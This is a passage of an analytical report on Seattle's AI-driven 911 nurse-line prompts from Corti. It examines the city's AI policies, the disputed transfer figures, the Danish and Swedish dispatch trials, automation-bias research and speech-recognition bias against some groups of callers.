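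That is a little too strong. Corti had publicized its work in Seattle for years, as Beekman's own story pointed out, and its 2024 news release quoted the Fire Department's medical director on its "real-time prompting". The city also included the company in its list of AI pilots. Sundberg (2025), in *Harrell Pledges Seattle Will Be AI Leader, Plan Fuzzy on Details*, reviewed the city's 42 AI pilots for The Urbanist in September 2025 and found Corti among the 18 that the city counted as complete. Corti's two listed uses were the analysis of non-emergency calls and "Public Safety Triaging, Documentation, Quality Improvement & Training".

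So the word "triaging" could have alerted a reader who knew what to look for, but the entry would have misled most readers. It called the pilot complete while the software was processing every medical call, and it didn't mention that a prompt could steer a caller away from an ambulance. Sundberg was reading the list critically and had interviewed a linguist about the faults of AI transcription, but gave Corti one sentence and spent much more of the article on the police. If a reporter working on this subject had no reason to look into the entry, it can't count as notice to 911 callers.

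### The city's AI rules

In September 2025, Mayor Bruce Harrell's administration released the AI policy that contains the toolkit rule. The policy also prohibits some uses, and the chief technology officer is responsible for enforcing it. If the policy had existed in 2023, it would fairly clearly have covered the move from finished calls to live ones, because that was a new use.

Sundberg's reporting gives some reasons to doubt that the policy would have worked. The city's Office for Civil Rights did not help develop the AI plan, although the city intended to ask it to join a governance group later. Both Harrell and the plan relied on keeping a person in charge of decisions, which is also the Fire Department's main defense of the prompts. Emily Bender told Sundberg that this person sometimes "ends up taking the impact when something goes wrong", and so protects the organization that chose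 to automate. In Seattle that person would be the dispatcher, who did not choose the software and may have a few seconds to overrule it.

Katie Wilson, who took office as mayor in January 2026, has been more cautious about AI than Harrell was. According to The Next Web, she paused the expansion of Copilot within city government. Her spokesperson told Beekman, for the story that disclosed the system, that the administration was working on public rules for future uses of AI. The administration also promised a framework for reassessing uses "which were previously authorized".

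That framework is the one that matters for 911 calls, but the word "authorized" leaves its scope unclear. The council never authorized the prompts, though the Fire Department evidently did, since it signed the contracts and turned the prompts on. The framework will cover Corti if "authorized" means that someone in city government approved the tool. If it means that the tool passed a formal review, the framework would leave out the systems that most need one. The broader meaning is more likely because the spokesperson was answering a question about AI and 911, but the administration should put it in writing.

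A framework of this kind is also weaker than the ordinance, which is binding law and gives the council the final decision. A mayor can write, change or drop such a framework without a vote.

### The assessment of the note-taking app

Later in the summer, the city published the Seattle Fire Department's assessment of a different Corti AI product, Corti Assistant, a note-taking app for ambulance crews. The assessment is dated August 31, 2026. The pilot was due to start that month, so the department either finished the assessment just in time or began the pilot without it.

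A project may need such an assessment when the city's privacy staff flag it as high-risk. The assessment is not a surveillance impact report and does not lead to a council vote. But it weakens the argument about stored audio, because the city assessed the app's risks even though the department writes that the pilot does not include recording.

Patients can refuse the app, but part of the notice they get beforehand is inaccurate. Crews are to tell patients that none of their information "will be stored or accessed outside of where your official medical record exists", which is a separate system called ESO. Elsewhere in the same document, the department writes that Corti hosts the transcripts in its own cloud until it deletes them on a schedule, and that Corti's employees can see data with the department's permission, for example to fix a fault. The department probably meant to reassure patients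 that Corti wouldn't keep their information permanently.

The assessment does not mention accents, patients who speak little English, race, or speech impairments, which is a surprising omission for software whose first job is to turn speech into text. It describes errors in health care as potentially "life impacting" and acknowledges that both the transcription and the language model may produce inaccurate records. Its remedy is for the crew member to check the transcript, which works best when the crew member understood the patient. The assessment does discuss the environmental effects of running language models and whether the app might displace workers.

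In June, Assistant Chief Lombard had pointed to this assessment process as an example of the department's new openness, and anyone can now read how the app handles patients' data. But seven years after the 2019 warning, the department completed a formal AI assessment of a speech product from the same company without discussing whether the product understands everyone equally well. A review of the live prompts using the same form could omit that question too. This is a good reason to prefer the ordinance's process, which explicitly asks about racial bias.

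### Other 911 centers in Washington

Other counties in the state have mostly started with AI on non-emergency lines. The Next Web reports that Snohomish County's AI agent, Ava, made by the company Aurelian, has handled more than 220,000 such calls, and that Kitsap County has put Aurelian's system on a new non-emergency line. GeekWire reports a similar launch in the Tri-Cities area. Callers who reach an agent like Ava talk to the AI itself, so they have at least some chance of noticing it, and local news outlets covered the Snohomish and Kitsap launches. Ava stays off emergency calls, which is the contrast The Next Web draws between these systems and Seattle's, but Beekman reported that Snohomish County's 911 agency also uses an AI "co-pilot" on emergency calls. An assistant that works alongside the call-taker is much closer to Seattle's arrangement, and a caller would be just as unlikely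 to detect it without being told.

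## What Seattle's own figures show about the system

The main published result of the live prompts is a rise in transfers to the nurse line. The Fire Department's medical director, Michael Sayre, said the increase was more than 50%, which the department later corrected to 32%. Neither figure measures whether the additional callers belonged on the nurse line, and the yearly totals leave some doubt about whether transfers rose at all.

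### The 50% and 32% figures

Sayre gave his figure in a press release from Corti (2024) about the company's American growth, eight months after the prompts began. "We now send over 50 percent more referrals to nurse triage lines", he said, crediting Corti's technology and its prompts. He didn't say which periods he was comparing. In late May 2026 a department spokesperson told Beekman that the increase was actually 32%. Beekman's story doesn't include the periods behind that number or an explanation of the error.

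A Corti spokesperson added that the increase was in line with the department's protocols. This is some evidence that dispatchers followed their rules, though a dispatcher who follows every rule can still transfer someone who turns out to need an ambulance.

The 32% rise in transfers doesn't measure how many callers were wrongly diverted. Suppose dispatchers had been transferring 1,000 calls a month. The corrected figure of 32% would mean 320 more transfers a month, rather than the 500 implied by the earlier 50%. If 310 of the 320 added callers had minor problems, the prompts would be working well, with 10 wrong diversions a month. If only 200 did, there would be 120 wrong diversions, and the department would still report a 32% rise.

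One would also expect almost any reminder to increase transfers. If the software had shown its message on randomly chosen calls, some dispatchers would probably have thought of the nurse line more often and transferred more calls to it.

### The yearly totals

When the nurse line opened in February 2022, Chief Scoggins said dispatchers would be able to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year, according to the Seattle Fire Department's launch notice (2022). The later counts come from the department's *2022 Annual Report* and *2023 Annual Report* and, for 2024, from AMR, as reported in Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* (2026).

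| Period | Transfers to the nurse line | Who counted |
|---|---:|---|
| 2022, from February | nearly 6,000 | Fire Department |
| 2022 and 2023 together (probably) | more than 15,500 | Fire Department |
| 2024, the first full year with prompts | about 7,400 | AMR |

The middle row is open to interpretation because the department wrote that in the nurse line's "second full year of operating" dispatchers "have transferred" more than 15,500 calls. This most likely means the total since the launch, in which case about 9,500 calls were transferred in 2023 and 22% fewer in 2024. If the department meant 2023 alone, transfers fell by more than half in the year after the prompts began.

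These totals can be reconciled with a 32% rise, but not easily. A total of 7,400 is 32% more than about 5,600. For the 2023 total to be 5,600, the department's running total would have to include calls up to roughly July 2024, which seems late for a report on 2023. AMR may count differently, for example by leaving out callers who hang up before a nurse answers. Or transfers may have dropped during 2023, and the department may have compared the months after the prompts with a few unusually low months before. In that case, some of the rise could have been a recovery that would have happened without the AI.

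None of this proves the 32% figure wrong. But the department has already corrected the number once, and it should publish the monthly counts.

Even at face value, the department's figures imply only a modest effect on its workload. If the prompts raised transfers by 32% to 7,400, they added about 1,800 in 2024, or five a day. The department sent crews to 111,319 incidents in 2023, so the prompts would have spared it at most 1.6% of its responses. Sayre's description of the result as "significantly relieving our first responders" seems generous, although five fewer runs could matter on a busy night. The department also reported that 4,400 of its 15,500 transfers, or 28%, avoided an ambulance trip. At that rate, 1,800 added transfers would avoid about 500 trips a year.

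The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year. If all of that paid for the prompts, each added transfer would cost about $145 and each avoided ambulance trip about $500. The cost of the prompts is probably lower, because the department also uses Corti's call-taking software and its checks on finished calls.

### What the prompts were supposed to do

Fire officials have described the purpose of the prompts in different ways. In the 2023 report, Scoggins wrote that the department had launched "an AI component to our dispatch system" to route calls more quickly. Elsewhere in the report, the department described a tool that helps dispatchers choose the most appropriate resources. Assistant Chief Lombard later said the purpose was consistency.

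(These two sentences also mean that the department had told the public about the AI, after a fashion. A caller would have had to read an annual report to find them, and neither mentions that the software listens to callers.)

Consistency is the only one of these aims with a recorded result, and the prompts did not achieve it. Sayre discussed the prompts at a University of British Columbia symposium in April 2025. According to Beekman, who drew on a report of the event, Sayre had hoped they would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but said this had not happened.

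The prompts could raise transfers without making dispatchers' transfer rates more alike, because dispatchers are free to ignore them and those who already liked the nurse line may follow them more often. For example, one dispatcher might transfer 2 of every 100 callers before the prompts begin and 2.2 afterward, while another goes from 8 to 11. Their average would rise by 32%, from 5 to 6.6, but the gap between them would grow from 6 to 8.8, so whether a caller gets an ambulance would depend even more on who answers.

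A more favorable reading is that dispatchers still use their own judgment. If they had simply obeyed the software, their rates should have moved closer together. This evidence is weak because some of the variation may come from the calls themselves. A dispatcher who works nights will hear different problems from one who works mornings.

Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that "we have now validated that this AI system can work", and that the next step was to use it on higher-acuity calls. In medical AI, validation usually means checking a program's output against patients' actual conditions, using cases the developers did not train it on. Beekman's account of the talk mentions no such test. A year later, Lombard had no metrics to share on patient outcomes. Sayre may have had unpublished results, but "can work" is a cautious phrase, and he may have meant only that the software runs on live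 calls and dispatchers respond to it.

The audience may explain some of the interest in more serious calls. The symposium was about cardiac arrest (CanSAVE, 2025), the subject of the Danish studies that made Corti well known. But a trial on minor complaints is poor evidence for expanding to serious ones.

### Corti's claims about faster calls

Corti has also claimed that its products made Seattle's call-taking faster. The headline of its November 2021 press release, which Beekman's story links to, advertised an "Improved Double-Digit PSAP Call Processing Time". (A PSAP, or public safety answering point, is a 911 center.) Corti's case study *Seattle's Emergency Services*, which puts the city's medical calls at 149,000 a year, states that "stroke calls alone decreased by 13% overall", presumably meaning that the calls got shorter. It also mentions "valuable minutes" saved in each call, but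 a 13% cut saves one minute only if the call used to last almost eight.

The case study attributes the time savings to changes the department made to the order and wording of dispatchers' questions, using Corti's protocol editor. Those savings came before the live prompts and resulted from having an editable script, which has little to do with AI that listens to callers.

The department's own figures, however, show that dispatch was slower in 2023 than in 2019. The national standard is to assign a unit to 90% of high-acuity fire and medical calls within 60 seconds of picking up the phone. Seattle met the 60-second limit on 64% of these calls in 2019, 66% in 2020 and 59% in 2021, according to the Seattle Fire Department's *2021 Annual Report*. The figure was 60% in 2022 and 51% in 2023.

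This doesn't refute Corti's claims. The measure includes fires, and emergency calls rose by 27% between 2020 and 2023, so dispatchers might have been even slower with the old script. The prompts can't have caused the 2023 drop, because they began only that December. Still, a resident who read the press release would have been misled about how quickly Seattle was sending help.

### Checking finished calls

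The department has a better case for using AI to review calls after they end. According to Corti, staff could previously review only 0.25% of calls reliably, and each review took 30 to 40 minutes. At 149,000 calls a year, that is about 370 reviews, or one a day. Reviewing every call by hand would take 75,000 to 99,000 hours a year, or full-time work for more than 40 people.

Staff also tended to review calls that somebody had complained about. This is a poor way to find unequal treatment because the sample will rarely include people who speak little English or don't know they can complain. Software that checks every call doesn't depend on complaints.

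Speech recognition should also work better for this job, because the software mainly checks whether the dispatcher asked the right questions. A caller's accent therefore matters less. Dispatchers are a small group, so developers can train the software on their voices.

The limitation is that a dispatcher can ask all the right questions and still draw the wrong conclusion. Beekman's story gives no figure for how many calls the AI now checks or how often human reviewers agree with it. The department has also relied on people. In 2021 it hired a quality assurance coordinator, and in December of that year it began a program, run through Corti, in which dispatchers review each other's calls.

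### The missing figures

Nothing the department and Corti have published about the transfers includes the numbers needed to judge the prompts. The city or its contractors should already have most of the necessary records.

| Missing figure | Where to look | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts shown | Corti's software logs | The city may need to ask Corti for them |
| Prompts followed | Logs matched with dispatch records | Some callers would have been transferred anyway |
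| Wrong diversions | Nurses' notes, repeat 911 calls, ambulance crews' records | Clinicians must agree on a definition |
| Later emergency visits and deaths | Crew records for some, hospital and death records for the rest | Needs data from outside the city and AMR |
| All of these by language, race, age and disability | Patient records, addresses, call recordings | Records are often incomplete |

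The first two are the easiest and could be ready within weeks. If dispatchers follow most prompts, that could mean the software is accurate or that they have stopped checking it. To tell which, reviewers would need to count how many of the wrong prompts dispatchers overruled.

A reasonable first step in identifying wrong diversions would be to find transferred callers who phoned 911 again within a day and then needed a paramedic. The department could run this search itself because the dispatch system stores phone numbers and addresses. The search would miss people who got a ride to the hospital from a relative and people who died without calling back. Clinicians should also review a random sample of transferred calls to help find these cases, without knowing which calls had a prompt.

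The department has made this harder by treating transferred calls as AMR's responsibility. According to Beekman, Scoggins told the City Council in September 2026 that such calls were "up to AMR to track". But Scoggins also said that fire officials meet AMR every quarter about the nurse line, so they could ask for the data then.

Breaking the results down by group would take the most work. Age should be in most patient records. Race may be missing for callers who never saw a crew, but reviewers could use the caller's neighborhood as a rough substitute. The department has some experience with this kind of analysis from 2022, when its fire prevention staff worked with a vendor on a dashboard that combines fire incidents with community data on race, household income and languages spoken at home. To identify accents and speech impairments, people would still have to listen to recordings.

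### Before-and-after comparisons and the university's evaluation

Even with all these figures, comparing the months before December 2023 with the months after would not isolate the AI's effect. The prompts began at the start of winter, when respiratory illness changes the mix of calls. Dispatchers had used the nurse line for less than two years and were still getting used to it. During 2023 the department also upgraded its Corti call-taking software, changed its radio system and trained new dispatchers. Any of these could have changed which callers dispatchers sent to the nurse line.

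A better method would be to turn the prompts on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others. Winter, staffing and experience would then affect both sets of weeks about equally. If wrong diversions were more common in the weeks with prompts, the prompts would be the likely cause. The same data would show how each dispatcher responds to the prompts, and so whether the consistency Sayre wanted is possible.

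The University of Washington may be doing something like this in its evaluation of the program's effectiveness, but Beekman's report of the September 2026 hearing doesn't identify the researchers, method, completion date or results. "Effectiveness" could mean more transfers, faster calls, more consistent dispatchers or fewer wrong diversions, and the prompts could achieve some of these but not others.

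It also matters who at the university runs the evaluation. Sayre is both a professor there and the Fire Department's medical director, and Corti's press release quoted him praising the prompts. The university also trains the department's paramedics. There is no evidence that Sayre is running the evaluation, and several of the system's critics work at the university too. But the evaluation would be more convincing if the people running it had no part in the program and published their method before they saw the results.

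## What trials and studies of Corti's AI in Denmark found

Michael Sayre, the Seattle Fire Department's medical director, also helped write the three main published studies of Corti's AI, all from Copenhagen. Two tested the software on recorded calls, where it recognized more cardiac arrests and strokes than trained staff had. The third was a randomized trial on live calls, in which dispatchers did little better when they could see the software's alerts than when they could not. The trial is the best available test of Seattle's claim that dispatchers still make the decision, although its alerts were very different from Seattle's.

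### Cardiac arrest in recorded calls

A dispatcher who recognizes a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions until help arrives, but dispatchers miss about a quarter of arrests. *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software could do better, using 108,607 calls that Copenhagen's emergency dispatch center received in 2014. According to a national register, 918 of these calls concerned a cardiac arrest.

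Corti's software turned each recording into text and classified the text. The researchers trained it on some of the calls and tested it on others. It recognized 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognized 72.5%. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for dispatchers. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 97.3% compared with 98.8%.

A specificity of 97.3% sounds as though the alerts would usually be right, but most of them were wrong:

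- True alerts: 84.1% of 918 arrests, or 772.
- False alerts: 2.7% of the 107,689 other calls, or about 2,908.
- Share of alerts that were right: 772 out of 3,680, or 21%.

The reason is that cardiac arrests are rare. There were 117 other calls for every arrest, so even a small error rate on those calls produced more false alerts than correct ones. If one call in ten had been about an arrest, 78% of the same software's alerts would have been correct. The dispatchers had the same difficulty, and only 33% of the arrests they suspected were real.

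More callers are suitable for a nurse than report a cardiac arrest, so this problem should be milder in Seattle. If 5% of medical calls are suitable for a nurse, roughly the share that dispatchers transferred in 2024, software with the Danish sensitivity and specificity would be right in 62% of its prompts but would still produce about ten wrong ones a day. Seattle's real figures could be better or worse.

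One weakness of the 2019 study is that the software classified each call at the end of the recording, after processing the dispatcher's speech as well as the caller's. An instruction to start chest compressions would show that the dispatcher had already recognized the arrest. This may partly explain why the software missed only 10 of the arrests that dispatchers recognized, while dispatchers missed 117 that the software recognized. But the software can't have relied on the dispatcher's recognition every time, because it was usually faster than the dispatcher.

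The timing also matters for Seattle, where the city's technology department has reported that the software processes only the first 30 seconds of a call. In the first 30 seconds, the software in Denmark had recognized fewer than half of the cardiac arrests it eventually identified.

Corti built the software, ran it on the recordings and returned the predictions to the researchers. Blomberg and colleagues write that the company had no influence on the study's design, results or conclusions. They declared no conflicts of interest, and two foundations paid for the work. This separation is reasonable, but a test run by someone other than the company would have been better.

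### The randomized trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then reported a trial of the same software on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The software estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second during each call. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In the intervention group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the control group, the software recorded the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

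The software processed 169,049 calls and missed about a quarter of the center's total because its servers were too small. The researchers randomized 5,242 calls so that dispatchers saw an alert in one group and not in the other. Most of these calls were false alerts, and the researchers compared the groups on the 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that met their criteria. Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of the arrests with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest in both groups, and alerts did not make them significantly more likely to start giving instructions for chest compressions.

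The software worked about as well as it had on recordings, recognizing 85.0% of cardiac arrests with a specificity of 97.4%. This is good evidence that the 2019 results were sound. But the model made little difference despite its accuracy.

The alerts had limited room to help, partly because the software and the dispatchers mostly recognized the same arrests. Dispatchers recognized 77.5% of arrests across all calls, but the trial included only calls that triggered an alert, in which arrests were easier to recognize. Dispatchers recognized 90.5% of those without help, so the alerts could add at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers planned the trial around a difference of 10 points, slightly more than was possible even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert. The result rules out a large benefit, but not a small one. By a rough calculation, it is compatible with anything from a loss of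 2 points to a gain of 7.

Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct, so dispatchers also had good reason to doubt them. Someone who has seen several false alarms will probably pay less attention to the next one. In the intervention group, dispatchers failed to recognize 22 cardiac arrests with the alert on their screens. When they did recognize an arrest, it was an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden. They seem to have mostly kept asking their usual questions.

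Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the software needed higher specificity. They calculated that following every alert would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 additional full emergency responses, or 28 for each additional arrest caught. That might be worthwhile for a condition that kills within minutes, but a dispatcher with limited ambulances would understandably hesitate.

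The trial has other limitations. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them. The researchers registered the trial in August 2019, almost a year after it began. None of the authors lists Corti as an affiliation. Two of them, Sayre and Peter Kudenchuk, work at the University of Washington.

A 2024 trial of a language model had a similar result, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to the model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

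### Stroke on a medical helpline

*A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues, 2023) tested Corti's software on callers more like those Seattle sends to the nurse line. They had called a separate Copenhagen helpline for problems that are not life-threatening but can't wait for a family doctor. The researchers trained the software on about 1.5 million helpline and emergency calls from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on 344,030 helpline calls from 2021, of which 757 concerned a stroke.

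The software recognized 63.0% of the strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers. It also raised fewer false alarms, so its advantage did not come from a lower threshold for flagging a stroke. In that respect, the evidence for its accuracy is stronger than in the cardiac arrest studies. But the test used recordings, so no call-taker saw the results while talking to a patient.

| Study | Calls processed | Confirmed cases | Recognized by software | Recognized by staff | Share of software's alerts that were right |
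|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blomberg and colleagues, 2019 | 108,607 | 918 arrests | 84.1% | 72.5% | 21% |
| Blomberg and colleagues, 2021, all calls | 169,049 | 1,110 arrests | 85.0% | 77.5% | 17.8% |
| Wenstrup and colleagues, 2023 | 344,030 | 757 strokes | 63.0% | 52.7% | 24.9% |

The main stroke result probably overstates the software's performance somewhat. The researchers left out calls for which the call-taker had not recorded a diagnostic category, because they could not compare the software with a person on those calls. The excluded calls included 679 more strokes, of which the software recognized only 48.3%.

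The researchers also checked which words most influenced the software, and "ambulance" counted most toward a prediction of stroke. Call-takers on this line rarely send ambulances, so the word often meant that the call-taker already suspected something serious. The researchers acknowledge that the software had learned to mimic that judgment. Most of the other influential words described symptoms, such as "double vision" and "numb". The classifier used only the transcript. If Seattle's version also uses callers' pace and tone, as the fire chief has said, this study did not test that feature.

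The study also shows that it is hard to be sure a problem is minor. About one helpline caller in 450 was having a stroke, and the staff and the software each missed more than a third of these strokes. At the same rate, the roughly 7,400 callers transferred to Seattle's nurse line in 2024 would have included about 16 people having a stroke. The true number could be quite different, because Seattle's callers had dialed 911 and a dispatcher had already questioned them.

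Corti was much more involved in this study than in the earlier ones. One author co-founded the company and is its chief technology officer, and two others worked there and held stock warrants. Corti contributed money and expertise, and it owns the models. Wenstrup and colleagues disclose all this. They write in their introduction that live feedback from such software "can improve the recognition" of cardiac arrest, but the randomized trial they cite found no significant improvement. They also report that Copenhagen has since put the cardiac arrest model into daily use.

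Researchers elsewhere are still at an early stage. In Norway, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, used software unrelated to Corti's to detect strokes from call recordings and patients' medical histories. Its sensitivity was 81.0% and its specificity 79.6%, but strokes made up 23% of the calls in their data. If strokes made up 1% of calls, only about one alert in 26 would be correct. The researchers had not yet adjusted the alert threshold for live use.

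### Age, sex and the groups left out

The Danish researchers did look for some differences between groups. In the stroke study, the software recognized 63.7% of strokes in men and 62.3% in women, a smaller gap than the call-takers had. In people aged 65 and over, it recognized 66.3% of strokes, compared with 53.5% for call-takers. In younger adults, it recognized 54.1%, compared with 50.5%. The improvement was much smaller for younger patients, and the gap between the age groups grew from 3 percentage points to 12.

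The 2019 cardiac arrest study included a search for groups that the dispatchers or the software might serve badly. Its published counts show that the software recognized 87% of arrests when a woman called and 81% when a man did, while dispatchers recognized 74% and 71%. The software's larger gap might be due to chance, or to men more often calling about strangers or from noisy places, but someone should follow it up before using the software widely. The report of the randomized trial gives the patients' ages and sexes but does not break the main result down by either.

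None of the three studies tested the software separately by race, accent, native language or speech disability. Wenstrup and colleagues said they had no data on race, ethnicity, language, accent or dialect. They expected their software to make more transcription errors with non-native speakers, as earlier research on call centers had found.

The paper came out on December 19, 2023, the month Seattle's live prompts began. Sayre, the Fire Department's medical director, co-wrote it, acknowledging much the same problem in another Corti product four years after the 2019 warning.

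### Whether the dispatcher really decides

Seattle fire officials and Corti say that dispatchers make the final decision and can ignore the prompts. The Copenhagen trial gives this claim some support, because dispatchers there had the same freedom and an alert on the main screen did not noticeably change how they handled most calls.

However, the comparison between the two groups covered only confirmed cardiac arrests, where the alert was right, so it did not measure how often a wrong alert changed a dispatcher's mind, which is the danger in Seattle.

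*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of software that has no connection to Corti. The trial covered 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became available while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The software estimated each patient's risk from the answers and notes that nurses had entered during the call. In a random half of the situations, the dispatcher could see which patient the software ranked highest. Dispatchers discussed the choice with the nurses and could overrule the software.

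Dispatchers' choices matched the ranking in 54.0% of cases when it was hidden and 80.9% when it was visible. Dispatchers had the final say in both groups, but showing them the ranking cut disagreements by more than half.

The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the software's help and 62.5% without it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Always following the software would have raised the figure to 72.2%, so on average dispatchers lowered it slightly by overriding the software.

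Dispatchers were also poor at telling when to trust the software. It marked each ranking as high or low confidence, and the high-confidence rankings were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the low-confidence ones. Yet dispatchers followed 81.7% of the high-confidence rankings and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones. Letting dispatchers overrule the software is a weak safeguard if they don't do so more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

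*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that tested wrong advice directly. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had invented the suggestions, so the figures don't predict how a real product would affect accuracy, but they show that even experts can give up a correct judgment.

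*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a phone call. Thirteen doctors spoke to simulated patients, and in about half of the consultations an AI followed the conversation and put suggestions on the screen. The AI helped overall, as the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it still gave that answer 38.8% of the time, because the cases were hard. This difference was not statistically significant, and the paper lists the product's maker among its authors' affiliations, but the result is in the same direction as that of the mammogram experiment.

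Explanations might not solve the problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer from an AI did no better after seeing its reasoning, though the estimates were very imprecise.

### Which danger is more likely in Seattle

Seattle's dispatchers could largely carry on as before when prompted, as the Danish dispatchers did, or usually follow the software, as the Swedish ones did. The Danish response was disappointing because the alerts could have saved lives, but the same response in Seattle would be fairly reassuring. If dispatchers ignored the prompts, the city would waste some money, but the software would not send anyone to the nurse line by mistake.

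A department spokesperson said the prompts raised transfers by 32%. If so, they changed many decisions, and the department can't cite that rise as a success while also treating the dispatcher's final say as enough protection against wrong prompts.

Danish dispatchers saw mostly false alerts and had little reason to trust them. Dispatchers would have more reason to trust prompts that were right nine times out of ten, and might then stop checking for errors. Greater accuracy can therefore make each remaining error more dangerous, even as it reduces the number of errors.

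The risk of deference also depends on how easily the dispatcher can check the software's suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A dispatcher can test a suspected cardiac arrest by asking whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. There is no such short test for whether a problem is minor, because the dispatcher has to rule out many serious conditions. In this respect, Seattle's prompts carry a greater risk of deference than cardiac arrest alerts.

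Accepting an alert in Copenhagen also meant committing an ambulance and a doctor, whereas accepting a prompt in Seattle sends the call to a nurse line and keeps a unit free, which is attractive on a busy night. Danish dispatchers could learn from the crew whether they had been right, but Seattle's fire chief has said that calls sent to the nurse line leave the department's system. Dispatchers have no reason to become more skeptical of the prompts if they never hear about wrong diversions.

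Seattle could use simulated calls to test, fairly cheaply and without risk to patients, how well its dispatchers' final say protects callers from wrong prompts. Actors would play callers with serious problems that sound minor, and the screen would show a wrong prompt in a random half of the calls. If dispatchers transferred many more callers when they saw the prompt, that would show that their final say offers limited protection. The actors could have different accents and speech impairments, which would also test one of the 2019 concerns.

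### What carries over to Seattle

The Danish work shows that Corti can build software that detects dangerous conditions from ordinary emergency calls, and that the software can stay accurate in live use. This makes it more plausible that the company could build a useful tool for Seattle. But in any city, even accurate software can raise many false alarms when a condition is rare, and it may not improve people's decisions.

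The Danish accuracy figures do not apply to Seattle. Seattle's software processes American English and looks for minor problems, and Blomberg and colleagues wrote that their results needed testing in other languages and organizations. Seattle's alert threshold would also have to be stricter than Copenhagen's, because a false alert in Seattle can delay an ambulance rather than send an unneeded one.

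The Swedish researchers chose patients whom a nurse had already approved for an ambulance, partly to avoid exposing anyone to the risks of a referral elsewhere. Seattle used its prompts for that kind of referral without first publishing a trial.

The Danish studies would better support a different use of the software, which is to warn dispatchers when a call they are about to transfer resembles a stroke or a cardiac arrest. A false warning would then lead to an unnecessary ambulance trip. Sayre's plan to extend the AI to higher-acuity calls may include warnings like these. But the Copenhagen trial suggests that dispatchers would need training and more reliable alerts before patients benefited much.

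## Whether speech and triage systems work equally well for all callers

The 2019 warning was sound. Speech recognizers still make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. Mistakes have become much rarer, but the ratio of error rates between groups has not clearly shrunk. It is less certain that these mistakes make Seattle's prompts more dangerous for the same groups, because a transcript error can either raise or lower the chance that a caller gets an ambulance.

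### From a wrong word to a wrong prompt

A speech recognizer learns least about the pronunciation of groups that rarely appear in its training recordings. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribed "pen" as "pin" and "test" as "tess" for speakers in Washington State. The same kind of error could turn "chest" into "chess", and a classifier that gives weight to the word "chest" would then miss it.

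*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) explains that speech recognizers favor probable word sequences, so an error can come out as a fluent sentence. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) quotes a case in which a speaker with an Indian accent said "grow sea monkeys" and the software wrote "go and see what happens".

The effect on the score depends on which words the recognizer misses. Suppose a caller says, "I twisted my ankle when I passed out." If the recognizer misses the last four words, the transcript mentions only a twisted ankle, and the score might rise from 0.20 to 0.94 and trigger a prompt. If it misses the words about the ankle instead, the score should fall. If the whole sentence is garbled, a well-designed classifier should also give a low score, because most callers need an ambulance and nothing suggests that this one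 doesn't.

A group of callers with more transcript errors won't necessarily get more wrong prompts. It could even get fewer, and be sent more ambulances than it needs. Errors are dangerous when they remove the alarming part of a caller's description and leave the mild part.

### When the transcript is right

A classifier can score callers unfairly even when the transcript is perfect, because it learns which words go with minor problems, and people describe the same illness in different words. If most heart attack patients in the training calls said "chest pain", someone who says "I feel heavy and I don't want to bother anyone" may get a prompt for the nurse line. A group that tends to talk this way would get more wrong prompts.

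The software could also learn bias from dispatchers' past decisions. Training the classifier on what was actually wrong with patients avoids this only for calls where someone recorded the outcome. If dispatchers transferred too many callers from one group and nobody found out what happened to them, the developers could easily count those transfers as correct, and the software would learn to repeat the mistake.

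The dialect itself may also affect how software judges a person. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) cites work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) on language models' covert negative stereotypes about African American English. Seattle's classifier may be a much simpler program, so this research is only a reason to test it.

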